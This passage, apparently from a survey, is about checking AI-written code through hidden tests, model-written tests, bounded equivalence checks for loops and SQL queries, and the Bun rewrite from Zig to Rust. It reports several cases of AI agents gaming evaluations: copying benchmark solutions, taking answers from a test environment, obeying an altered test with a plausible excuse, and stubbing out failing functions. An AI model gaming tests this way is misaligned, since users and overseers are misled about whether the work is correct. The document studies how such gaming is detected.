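Keeping tests hidden takes some care when an agent can write files anywhere in the project. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes a procedure that adds the tests only after the agent has stopped. It first restores any test file the agent may have edited and deletes any new file whose name clashes with one of the hidden tests. It then checks that the test program can find the tests and records a failure if it finds none, because some systems report success when they have no tests to run.

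Models can still get answers by other routes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's second audit because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. OpenAI found that models had memorised answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol obtained answers from METR's test environment.

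Even perfect secrecy would not make the specification more complete. The wrong patches that Wang and colleagues and the SWE-ABS study found had passed tests that the agents were not supposed to see. Secrecy may also cause the tests to reject more correct patches. An agent that could read the pylint tests, for example, would know to name its function `get_annotation`.

An evaluator can instead have a model write new tests for each issue, which no agent can have seen in training. Lu and colleagues measured how well this works on 619 tasks, using 82,579 patches that coding agents had produced. They ran each patch through the benchmarks' official tests and called it correct if it passed. A model then wrote its own tests for the issue, and the researchers compared the verdicts. These are three of the 12 agents they tried:

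| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

Tests make no mistakes on a task only if they fail on the old code, pass with the human patch and classify every other patch correctly. This standard is very strict because there are about 133 other patches per task. Tests that classified each patch correctly 98% of the time, independently, would get all 133 right on only about 7% of tasks. The middle columns are a better guide to practical use. If half of an agent's patches are correct, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would accept about 25 correct patches and at most six wrong ones out of every 100. Over 80% of the accepted patches would then be correct, but half of the correct patches would be rejected.

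That may be a reasonable trade-off, because the user can ask for more patches. Asking for more does not help when the new tests require something arbitrary that most correct patches lack. In one example, the issue was that Caddy, a web server, would not start if its settings listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected a correct patch because they required an error when the list was empty. They also accepted a patch that fails the official tests, because they did not check the order of the addresses. The issue specifies neither the error nor the order. Both sets of tests were partial specifications, and where they conflicted, the researchers had to treat the official tests as right.

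PatchDiff and SWE-ABS avoid some of this guesswork by comparing a patch with the human-written one, but a new issue has no human-written patch yet.

People, or models in their place, can also review the agents' work. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 look for cheating in records of agents' attempts. The models caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an altered test required Django to prefer an outdated setting that the issue had asked it to stop using. The agent complied and said this preserved compatibility with older versions, and the reviewing model accepted the explanation.

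METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that mid-2024 to late-2025 agents wrote and that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They also judged human-written patches, which let METR adjust for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* lists the reasons for rejection as poor code quality, breaking other parts of the project and failing to do the main job.

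A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 11% or 20% above. METR also points out that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to comments, so some of the rejected patches might have needed only a small correction.

Reviewers also approve patches that do not work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Of 30 merged patches, 18 met the study's standard for improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. The sample is small, and speed is harder to judge from reading code than most properties, since slow code returns the same answers as fast code. But the tests that came with the patches gave reviewers little help, because in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the old code and so could not show that the patch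 had changed anything. SWE-bench would have excluded such cases, because it requires at least one test that fails before the fix.

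## Loops and database queries checked up to a bound

A bounded equivalence check covers every input up to a stated size, unlike a set of tests. It suits programs with one unbounded part, such as a loop that can run for any number of steps or a query on tables with any number of rows. Researchers have used these checks on loops and database queries written by language models and found differences in many that had already passed their tests.

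### Turning two programs into one formula

To bound a loop, the evaluator replaces it with a fixed number of copies of its body, which programmers call unrolling. To bound a database query, the evaluator allows at most K rows in each table. A tool then translates both programs into logical formulas in which the inputs are unknowns, and adds the condition that the outputs differ. An SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") searches for values that make the whole formula true.

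Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, illustrate this with a table that has a column of whole numbers called id. One query returns every id above 1 and the other every id above 2. If the table has a single row, whose id is x, the results differ exactly when

(x > 1 and x ≤ 2) or (x > 2 and x ≤ 1).

The only solution is x = 2, so a table containing just the id 2 is a diverging input. If the second query returned every id of at least 2, the condition would be "x > 1 and x < 2, or x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 1". No whole number satisfies that, so the solver would prove the queries equivalent on every table with one row.

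A bounded check can end in three ways. If the solver finds a solution, the evaluator has a diverging input and can confirm it by running both programs. If the solver shows that none exists, the programs are equivalent on all inputs within the bound. If the solver runs out of time or memory, or the tool cannot translate one of the programs, the evaluator has learned nothing about whether the programs are equivalent.

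The solver often runs out of time. It turns arithmetic on ordinary fixed-width numbers into a Boolean circuit and then has to solve Circuit Satisfiability, and each extra loop step makes the circuit larger.

Two queries proved equivalent up to a bound may also differ beyond it. Suppose one query returns the ten most recent orders and another returns the twenty most recent. On a table with at most five rows, both return every order, so a check with K = 5 proves them equivalent up to that bound. They differ once the table has eleven rows. Anyone who reads these two queries can see that five rows are too few, but a safe bound is not always so easy to see.

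### Loops that handle eight numbers at a time

Most processors can add or multiply several pairs of numbers with one instruction. Rewriting a loop to use such instructions, known as vectorising it, can make it much faster. Compilers do this automatically, but only when they can establish that it is safe. In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite 149 short C loops from a standard compiler test suite so that each instruction handled eight integers. The best result ran 9.4 times as fast as a compiler's version.

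They began with what they call checksum tests, which fill the arrays with random numbers, run both versions of the loop and compare the outputs. One loop, s453, multiplies the first number in a list by 2, the second by 4, the third by 6 and so on. GPT-4's first version used a group of eight multipliers but set them all to 2 at the start, so it got the first number right and the next seven wrong. The tests caught this, and GPT-4 received the actual and expected outputs and tried again. Its second version passed the tests. It started with the multipliers 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16, and added 16 to each after every group of eight numbers.

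The researchers then used Alive2, a bounded checker for LLVM, the software on which the C compiler Clang and many others rely. Clang translates both versions of the loop into LLVM's intermediate language, and Alive2 translates that into formulas. One step of the new loop does the work of eight steps of the old one, so the researchers unrolled the old loop eight times and the new one once. For s453, both versions then amount to the same equations, where b₀ to b₇ are the inputs and a₀ to a₇ the outputs:

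a₀ = 2b₀, a₁ = 4b₁, …, a₇ = 16b₇

Alive2 proved the two versions equivalent up to this bound. The proof covers all 2^256 (about 10^77) possible groups of eight 32-bit numbers, but not lists of 16 numbers. If GPT-4 had added 15 to the multipliers instead of 16, the first eight outputs would still be right and the proof would still succeed, but one random test on 16 numbers would almost certainly expose the mistake. So tests and bounded checks can each catch faults that the other misses.

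The proof also depends on two assumptions that Taneja and colleagues made to keep the formulas manageable. The first is that the original loop's number of steps is a multiple of eight. The paper's final version of s453 needs this assumption, because on a list of 13 numbers it computes the first eight outputs but not the other five. The second is that different arrays do not overlap in memory. If a loop sets each element of an array a to the matching element of b plus 1, and b starts one place before a in memory, each result depends on the previous one, so computing eight at once gives wrong answers. Most callers probably never pass overlapping arrays, but only the original loop handles them correctly.

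### Loops that passed the tests

For each of the 149 loops, the researchers generated 100 versions and counted the loop as passing if at least one version passed the checksum tests. By that standard 125 loops passed, compared with 72 when GPT-4 had only one attempt. Generating more versions gives correct ones more chances to appear, but it also gives wrong ones more chances to pass by luck. Alive2 then checked the 125 in three rounds:

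| Round | Loops checked | Proved equivalent up to the bound | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive2 alone | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| With simpler unrolling | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| One array position at a time | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |
| All rounds | 125 | 57 | 37 | 31 |

The second round used the assumption about multiples of eight. If the loop can end only after a whole group of eight, the formula can leave out the seven stopping checks within each group. This small change settled more than half of the undecided loops. The last round replaced one large question about eight array positions with eight small ones. This works only if no step depends on another, and just five loops met that condition.

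Of the loops that had passed the checksum tests, Alive2 proved 46% equivalent within the bound, refuted 30% and left 25% undecided. Taneja and colleagues report 61 refuted loops in total, including the 24 that had failed the checksum tests.

One of the 37 is a loop called s124. At each position where the number in the array b is positive, the original adds that number to a product of two other numbers. Otherwise, it reads a number from the array c and adds that instead. GPT-4's version reads from both arrays every time, computes both sums and keeps the one it needs. This gives the same results as long as the program may read c at every position. But if all the numbers in b are positive, the original never reads c, so a caller could supply an array that is too short. The new version would then read memory beyond the end of c, which is undefined behaviour in C. The program might still return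 the right answer, or it might crash. Taneja and colleagues explain that the tests missed the fault because undefined behaviour does not show up in every run.

Alive2 rejects this version because it checks for refinement, a one-way relation that takes undefined behaviour into account. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define it by what the original does on each input:

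- If the original does something immediately undefined, such as dividing by zero, the new version may do anything.
- If the original returns "poison", LLVM's marker for a meaningless value such as the result of a forbidden overflow, the new version may return anything but must not do anything immediately undefined.
- If the original returns a proper value, the new version must return the same value and do nothing immediately undefined.

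When neither program has undefined behaviour, refinement is the same as equivalence.

This is the right standard for a compiler, which has to preserve the behaviour of code whose callers are unknown. A programmer who always supplies full arrays could use GPT-4's s124 safely. If many of the 37 refuted loops differ from the originals only in this way, 30% overstates how often a user would get wrong numbers. For a user who can't control how other people call the code, 30% is a fair figure for loops that passed random tests and should not have.

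Alive2 still leaves many cases undecided. Liao and colleagues gave it 30 correct transformations of loop-free code, and it confirmed 20 and timed out on the other 10. It also handles only one bit width at a time, so a proof for 32-bit integers does not cover 64-bit ones. For code with loops, the user has to choose between a shallow unrolling that misses faults in later iterations and a deep one that the solver cannot finish. Liao and colleagues' own tool avoids the bound by having a model write proofs that a separate program checks.

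### A wrong loop that passed both checks

In *VecTrans*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead had a model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite loops in ordinary C so that the compiler could vectorise them. Their system tested each rewritten loop and then checked it with Alive2. It vectorised 24 of 51 functions that compilers had failed to vectorise, but it also produced a wrong version of a loop called s481 that passed both checks.

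Without an outer loop that repeats the work, the original and the rewritten version amount to this in Python:

```python
def s481(a, b, c, d):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        if d[i] < 0: return
        a[i] += b[i] * c[i]

def s481_new(a, b, c, d):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        if d[i] < 0: return
    for i in range(len(a)):
        a[i] += b[i] * c[i]
```

The original updates the array a until it reaches a negative number in d, then stops. The new version first searches all of d for a negative number, and if there is one, it makes no updates. Suppose d starts with 1 and −1 and every number in the other arrays is 1. The original changes the first element of a from 1 to 2 and stops at the second, while the new version leaves a unchanged.

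DeepSeek-V3 had written the tests, and their random inputs were mostly positive. Without a negative number in `d`, both versions update the whole array. To guard against weak tests for functions like this one, which change an array instead of returning a value, the researchers replaced the rewritten version with an empty function and required the tests to fail. Tests with only positive inputs meet that requirement, because the original changes `a` and an empty function does not. Such tests can therefore pass the check without ever reaching the branch that a negative number triggers.

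Better random inputs would have exposed the fault quickly. If each number in d were as likely to be negative as positive, a test on a long array would reveal the difference whenever the first number was positive, which is about half the time. Ten such tests would all miss it only about once in a thousand tries.

Zheng and colleagues attribute Alive2's mistake to bounded checking, since Alive2 unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and does not examine runs that need more steps. In the example above, the versions differ by the second step, so unrolling both loops twice should have been enough to reveal the difference. The explanation does fit a bound of one step. On an array with more than one element, a run finishes within one step only if the first number in d is negative, and then both versions do nothing. Alive2 would have correctly proved that the versions agree on those inputs, but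 this shows almost nothing about the loop. A report that a program is "verified" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the bound and roughly which runs fit within it.

In the experiments, removing Alive2 reduced the share of functions that the system vectorised successfully from 46% to 33%, and removing the tests instead reduced it to 25%. Zheng and colleagues think the tests were more useful because they work on any program that runs, whereas Alive2 often fails on complicated ones.

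### Searching for a database on which two queries differ

SQL is the standard language for retrieving information from databases, and a text-to-SQL system turns a question in English into an SQL query. BIRD, a widely used benchmark for such systems, provides a human-written reference query and a database for each question. The evaluator runs the generated query and the reference query on that database, and counts the generated query as correct if both return the same set of rows. This is differential testing with a single input, the database, although it may contain over 100,000 rows.

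Even a large database may lack the row that would show that two queries differ. *SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a BIRD question about districts where the average income is over $8,000 but no more than $9,000. The generated query selects incomes above 8,000, while the reference query selects incomes between 8,000 and 9,000, which in SQL includes 8,000. The lowest value in that column of BIRD's database is 8,110, so both queries return the same rows and the benchmark accepts the generated one. To show that the queries differ, a solver only has to find a small database with a district at exactly 8,000.

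Klopfenstein and colleagues built SpotIt to search for such databases. It uses an existing bounded checker, VeriEQL, which they extended to handle more of the text and date operations common in these queries. SpotIt first allows at most one row per table. If the solver proves that the queries are equivalent at that size, SpotIt raises the limit by one row and tries again, up to five rows. It stops at the first difference, so the database it finds has as few rows as possible, and a person can usually see quickly what went wrong.

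SpotIt then creates the database in SQLite, an ordinary database program, and runs both queries. The results differed in 93–96% of cases. The rest were false alarms, partly because the formulas only approximate some SQL operations and partly because SQL doesn't fully specify some results. For example, if two posts are tied for the most views, a query for the most viewed post may return either of them, and the formula can give a different one from SQLite. Re-running the queries removes these false alarms with little extra computation, so a mistake in the translation can't by itself make a generated query fail.

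Klopfenstein and colleagues tested ten text-to-SQL systems on 1,533 BIRD questions, using SpotIt only on queries that had passed the usual comparison. Scores fell by between 9.8 and 13.5 percentage points. These were the four leading systems:

| System | Score on the fixed database | Rank | Score with SpotIt | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL with XiYanSQL | 71.3% | 1 | 58.8% | 3 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 2 | 59.8% | 1 |
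| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 3 | 55.9% | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 4 | 59.5% | 2 |

The bottom four systems kept their places. The new order at the top is uncertain, because only 1.3 points, or about 20 questions, separate first place from fourth. Alpha-SQL's fall is more convincing, since it finished four points behind a system it had narrowly beaten before.

The researchers also tried every bound from one row to seven on the queries from CSC-SQL with XiYanSQL. Going from one row to two exposed many more differences, but going beyond three exposed few more. Most differences in these queries therefore seem to show up with only two or three rows, though a query for the top ten items would need more.

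SpotIt lowers a score only when it finds a difference. A query keeps its pass if SpotIt proves it equivalent up to five rows, but also if SpotIt cannot translate it or the solver runs out of time. On BIRD, SpotIt failed to translate only 3–6% of the queries that had passed, so this has little effect on the scores. The effect is much larger on Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark, where the OmniSQL system passed the usual comparison on 46 of 135 questions. SpotIt could translate only 28 of those 46 queries and found differences in 16 of them. OmniSQL's score fell from 34.1% to 22.2%, but the lower score still counts as passes the 18 queries that SpotIt could not translate.

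### When the reference query is wrong

In the income example, the generated query was right and the reference query was wrong, because the question asked for incomes over $8,000. Klopfenstein and colleagues took a random sample of 50 queries by CSC-SQL with XiYanSQL and examined the databases on which the generated and reference queries gave different results. The reference query was wrong in 64% of cases and the generated query in 26%. The question was ambiguous in the other 10%.

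To answer one question, a query had to return the birthday of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The database records normal results as "-" or "+-". The reference query's condition was, in effect, "the result is not '-', or '+-'". Its writer presumably meant "neither '-' nor '+-'", but SQLite treats the '+-' on its own as false, so the query counts patients with "+-" as abnormal. The reference query and the generated query returned the same birthday on BIRD's database. SpotIt found a database with a single patient, whose result was "+-", on which the reference query returned that patient's birthday and the generated query correctly returned nothing.

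SpotIt found differences in about 192 queries by CSC-SQL with XiYanSQL that had passed the usual comparison on a fixed database. If 26% of these were the system's own mistakes, as in the sample of 50, they number about 50 and account for three of the 12.5 points it lost. The sample is small, so the true figure could easily be two points or five. For most of the other queries, the system lost credit for not reproducing a person's mistake in the reference query. The fixed database had hidden those mistakes, so the usual comparison was often fairer to the system than SpotIt's. Checking more thoroughly against a reference program catches more false accepts, but it also creates false rejects if the reference is wrong.

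Disagreement between several systems and the reference was a good sign that the reference was faulty. On 36 questions, all ten systems wrote queries that passed the usual comparison but that SpotIt distinguished from the reference. The reference was wrong in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three, and all ten systems were wrong in the other two.

Klopfenstein and colleagues suspect that the same applies to many queries that failed the usual comparison. On each of 294 questions, CSC-SQL with XiYanSQL failed, as did at least eight of the other nine systems. If the references for all these questions are faulty, even a perfect system could not score much above 80% on BIRD. The researchers did not check these questions by hand, and some may just be hard.

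### Which databases should count

A solver may show that two queries differ by finding a database that no organisation would have. One BIRD question asks for the average playing speed of a football team. The generated query uses SQL's average function, which skips missing values. The reference query adds up the speeds and divides by the number of rows, including rows where the speed is missing. SpotIt found a database with two rows, one with a speed of −2 and one with no speed. The generated query returns −2 and the reference query returns −1. In the real database no speed is missing, so the two queries return the same result.

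SpotIt+, the 2026 follow-up, tries to exclude such databases. It searches the benchmark's own data for regularities, such as a column having no missing values, its numbers staying within a range, or one column determining another. It found 6,264 across BIRD's 11 databases. The researchers then used the language model GPT-5.1 to judge which would hold in general rather than being accidents of the data, and 1,916 remained. The solver may use only databases that satisfy these 1,916.

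With these restrictions, the ten systems scored 6.1 to 8.8 points lower than under the usual comparison, whereas SpotIt without them gave drops of 8.7 to 12.5 points in the same experiment. The restrictions therefore removed between a quarter and a third of the differences for each system. The remaining differences can arise in databases that look fairly realistic, though some still come from faulty reference queries.

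A restriction that is too tight can also hide a real fault. Incomes in BIRD's database range from 8,110 to 12,541. A solver confined to that range could never try 8,000, so it would miss the difference between the two income queries. GPT-5.1 widened the range, so SpotIt+ still found the difference. Over the whole benchmark, the model's review changed each system's score by less than one point. Tremante and colleagues leave the final choice of restrictions to the user. This seems right, because which databases are possible is part of the specification and can't be determined from a few thousand rows of existing data.

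*ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice explicit in a tool for developers, by letting the user decide whether values may be missing and whether duplicate rows matter. For example, a query that counts school names and one that counts school codes give different answers if a name is missing, but the same answer if every school must have one. ParSEval uses a solver to create small test databases that together exercise each part of a query, for instance by including rows that satisfy a condition and rows that do not. It runs the queries on these databases but does not try to prove that no other small database would distinguish them. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a proof up to a bound, but stronger than a pass on one fixed database.

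Developers have also begun to use bounded checks in training. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes a model whose reward depends partly on VeriEQL. When a generated query returns the same result as the reference query, VeriEQL spends up to 30 seconds checking whether the two are equivalent on tables of up to two rows. This should make it harder for the model to earn a reward when results match only by chance. It also makes mistakes in the reference queries more harmful, because the model can lose its reward for writing a correct query that differs from a wrong reference.

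## A large program rewritten in another language

When somebody rewrites a program in another language, the old version can serve as a reference program for the new one. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rewrite Bun, a popular tool for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, in Rust. The original was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers free memory by hand, and the rewrite took eleven days. Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he was tired of fixing crashes and memory leaks one at a time. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that programmers make when they free memory by hand. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had a stake in the result.

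### How Sumner checked the port

The old code served as the main specification. Sumner asked for Rust that looked like a mechanical conversion of the Zig, with as few changes in behaviour as possible. He and Claude first wrote a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Claude also worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, because Rust requires this information and Zig does not.

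Bun's existing test suite was the other part of the specification. It is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. That is far more than most projects have, but it is still a partial specification.

Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 instances of Claude running at once. Typically one instance wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing instances did not see the first one's reasoning. In one case, they found code that asked a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used that memory and freed it a second time. The code compiled without errors, and a test could also have missed the fault, because a program that uses freed memory sometimes still gives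 the right output.

Before any tests could run, Claude had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors. At first it removed some by replacing the functions that contained them with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and he reports that the problem stopped within hours. Within two days of the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

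One test failed because it required the new version to have the same limit as the old one. The test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error message. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file successfully.

Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but this does not rule out edits. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints that the developers had changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. They could reasonably have changed the nesting test, but the number of passes does not show whether every edit was as harmless.

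### Faults that the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, faults that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means something different. One of them, simplified, was this:

```
assert(insert_stale(file) == expected)           // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)    // Rust
```

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the call to `insert_stale` inside it always runs. Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line from release builds, which users normally get. The call notified Bun's development server of a file it might need to refresh, so removing the call broke refreshing in some projects. Debug builds still worked, so testing them would not have revealed the fault.

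Another regression came from a placeholder number that Claude had put in and never replaced. It lowered the limit on stored long file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

Nineteen regressions are few for a program of this size, but they are only the ones people had noticed in less than two months. Bun had not yet made the Rust version its stable release, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had used it since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code. This use tested the Rust version on a very large scale, though probably mostly the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses.

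The stable release followed on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) claims fixes for over 2,900 issues since version 1.3, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists another 166 in October. These totals are weak evidence about the port because they also include old bugs and faults in new features. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen complains of repeated delays and over 5,000 open pull requests, which is evidence about how the project is run but not about whether the two versions behave alike.

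The sharpest criticism of the testing came from Zig's creator, who has an obvious interest in the matter. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust a test suite to catch the faults in a million new lines when it had missed so many in the old code. This is a fair objection to treating a passing test suite as proof of correctness. But the port only had to be no worse than the Zig version, and Rust's compiler catches many of the memory errors that the tests had missed. The compiler can't fully check for such errors in code marked "unsafe", which made up about 4% of the total in July, and it accepted the faulty `debug_assert!` line.

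### Inputs without expected answers

A port is the best case for black-box testing because the old program supplies the expected output for any input it can run. A tester can therefore use differential fuzzing, which runs both programs on automatically generated inputs and compares their outputs.

Random testing would have been a good way to find another of Bun's regressions. Some text files start with a two-byte mark that identifies their encoding. If an odd number of bytes followed the mark, the Zig version ignored the last byte, but the Rust version crashed. About one random file in 131,000 has both the mark and an odd length. At 10,000 random files a second, a tester would produce one after about 13 seconds on average.

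Sumner does not describe comparing the two versions on generated inputs. After the merge, the team began to fuzz Bun's parsers, the parts that read JavaScript and other formats. By July, the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Sumner writes that the team had constantly fuzzed other parts of the Zig version, but Kelley says the team had told him it fuzzed nothing.

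Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, built differential fuzzing into a system that translates C into Rust. They used 50 C files, 30 of which contained unpublished code for cars that the models should not have seen in training. For each translation that compiled, the system generated a test program that turned random bytes into suitable arguments, called the C and Rust functions with them and compared the results. A translation counted as a success if the fuzzer found no difference within a time limit. Otherwise, the model received the difference and tried again, up to a total of five attempts.

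With GPT-4o mini, pass@5 was 69% when the model had one attempt per run and 79% when it had up to five. By then pass@5 for merely producing Rust that compiled was 100%, so the remaining failures were mostly differences in behaviour. Success depended heavily on length:

| Length of the C file | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 tokens | almost always succeeded |
| 500 to 1,000 tokens | sometimes succeeded |
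| Over 1,000 tokens | mostly failed |

The average file had only 40 lines and the longest had 296. Bun's Zig files averaged about 370 lines, so the length at which translation starts to fail depends on the model and how much help it gets. Newer models also did better in Weiss and colleagues' experiment. The success rate may fall more steeply with length than the table shows, because a longer function usually has more behaviour for the fuzzer to explore in the same time, and a translation counts as a success if the fuzzer misses its faults.

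*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) found a similar trend when models restructured programs within one language. Fuzzing showed that 22% of the restructured HumanEval programs behaved differently from the originals, compared with 32% for APPS, a harder set. In each set, about a fifth of the programs whose behaviour had changed still passed the tests.

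Migrating whole projects remains difficult for newer models. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) ran 26 configurations of coding agents on each of its migration tasks. No run passed every behavioural check on the task of moving a project from JavaScript to Rust. During Bun's rewrite, an engineer watched the agents for most of 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong.

### Good oracles and poor comparisons

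Having the old program doesn't help if the tester never runs it on an input that exposes a defect, or compares only part of the output. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) found 160 defects in published translations from 11 systems, with at least one from every system. Of these defects, 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations. For 81 of these, the published check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposed the defect.

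One function should return the nth hexagonal number, n(2n − 1), but the Rust version returns n². For n = 3, it returns 9 instead of 15. The system recorded this translation as passing both a fuzzer and a bounded check. The published bounded check ran the Rust function on 12 and ended before it reached the C version, so it never compared the two. Even a working comparison would have missed the fault, because the check allowed only 0 and 1 as inputs for the C version, and the two formulas agree on both.

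Other checks ran an input that triggered a fault, but altered or discarded the output that would have shown it. For a compression program, one system passed the Rust version's output through a repair tool before checking it. In a translation of `head`, which prints the start of a file, the Rust version loses 4,095 bytes of the file that the system's test uses. The test sends the output to a device that always reports a full disk, so nobody sees that the bytes are missing.

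Hassnain planted bugs to find out how much his tests would miss. The tests caught 91% of the planted bugs in one system's translation but only 20% in another's, so there are probably many more defects than the 160 found. Only one of the 34 translation systems he surveyed had a check that had been tested on translations known to be wrong.

### What the outputs do not show

Two versions can return the same output and still differ in ways that matter to users. In Bun's old version, each run of its bundler, which combines a project's files, failed to release about 3 MB of memory. After 2,000 runs in one process, the old version held 6,745 MB and the new one 609 MB. By contrast, *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation enables Rust as a full stack bioinformatics* (2026) reports that several of its Rust translations use more memory than the originals. A tester can measure memory use, but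 has to decide how much of an increase to allow.

Running time matters most in code that handles secrets. If a password check takes slightly longer when more of the guess is right, an attacker can measure the delay and work out the password piece by piece. A port could introduce this weakness and still accept and reject the same passwords as the original.

Concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once, makes even the outputs hard to compare. The result may depend on which part runs first, so two correct versions can produce different outputs, and a faulty version can match a correct one by chance. One bug in the Zig version crashed Bun only if the garbage collector, which frees unused memory, read a value while another part of the program was still changing it. A test that calls one function at a time would not reveal such a fault.

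Where the original program's behaviour is undefined, there is no right answer to compare the translation with. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes asking three models to translate a C function that adds 1 to an integer into Python. All three wrote code that returns `n + 1`. For the largest value the C type can hold, the addition is undefined in C, while Python returns a larger number. Trail of Bits treats this as a change of meaning. Under the refinement rule that Alive2 uses, the translation is correct, because any result is acceptable where the original is undefined. The translation would still break a system whose developers relied on their compiler's behaviour in that case.

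Hassnain applied the stricter view of C and counted a difference only on inputs where he found no undefined behaviour in the original. This avoids counting the C programmer's mistakes against a translation, but it can leave out faults that any user would notice. One translation of `uniq`, which removes repeated lines, crashes where the original works. He did not count the crash because the original adds zero to a null pointer on every input it reads, and the C17 standard leaves that undefined.

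The old program can also be wrong. In 12 of Hassnain's 160 defects, the Rust code matched a bug fix or a recorded expected answer instead of the C code. They count as defects only because he used the C code as the oracle. Sumner reports that the new Bun fixes 128 bugs that still occur in the last Zig version, and a perfect comparison would flag each of them as a difference. The port also copied at least one old bug, an off-by-one error at the end of a list. The smaller limit on file names made it easier to trigger, and Rust then stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end. Someone has to decide which differences to keep, and a comparison won't flag a bug that both versions share.

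Finally, a port may match the original's behaviour but fail to achieve what people wanted from it. One submission to *SWE Refactor Bench* translated a C library into Rust and passed all 4,184 behavioural checks, but scored zero. It had copied the C design into unsafe Rust, pointer by pointer, which gives up most of the protection people usually move to Rust for.

### Why a model's translations need checking each time

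People sometimes argue that programmers will soon check a language model's output against their source code as rarely as they check a compiler's. Trail of Bits objects that a compiler has to preserve a program's meaning, whereas a model may give different code each time it receives the same request. The lack of fixed rules seems more important than the randomness, because a model with all randomness switched off could still return the same wrong translation every time.

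A compiler applies fixed translation rules, so someone can prove once that the rules preserve the meaning of every program the compiler accepts. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a small JavaScript engine, including a compiler, with proofs that extend down to the machine code. AI agents wrote the engine and the proofs in four weeks under one researcher's guidance. If the proofs are valid and cover the properties users need, users don't have to trust the model that wrote such a compiler or check each program it compiles.

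Most compilers have no such proof, and they make mistakes. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) used agents to search for valid Rust programs that give wrong results because of known faults in LLVM, which Rust's usual compiler also relies on. But when developers correct a faulty rule, the correction applies to every program compiled afterwards. Sumner's guide for translating Zig into Rust resembled a set of compiler rules, but nothing guaranteed that Claude would follow it in all 1,448 files. The Bun port is therefore good evidence about Bun and much weaker evidence about the next program the same model translates.

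One of the systems Hassnain tested has a language model rewrite Rust produced by C2Rust, a conventional translator with fixed rules. He found nine defects in four standard Unix utilities, all from the model's rewrites, while the C2Rust version agreed with the original C. The model had a harder job, since C2Rust puts most of its output in unsafe blocks and, as Weiss and colleagues note, leaves code that is hard to maintain. Anyone who wants the safer and more readable version has to check it again after every rewrite.

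## Searching for differences and supplying proofs

A language model can show that two programs differ by supplying an input on which they diverge, or that they are equivalent by supplying a proof, which is usually much harder to write. Two related experiments trained models to supply such evidence. The first used only diverging inputs, and the second also used proofs.

### A game about hidden differences

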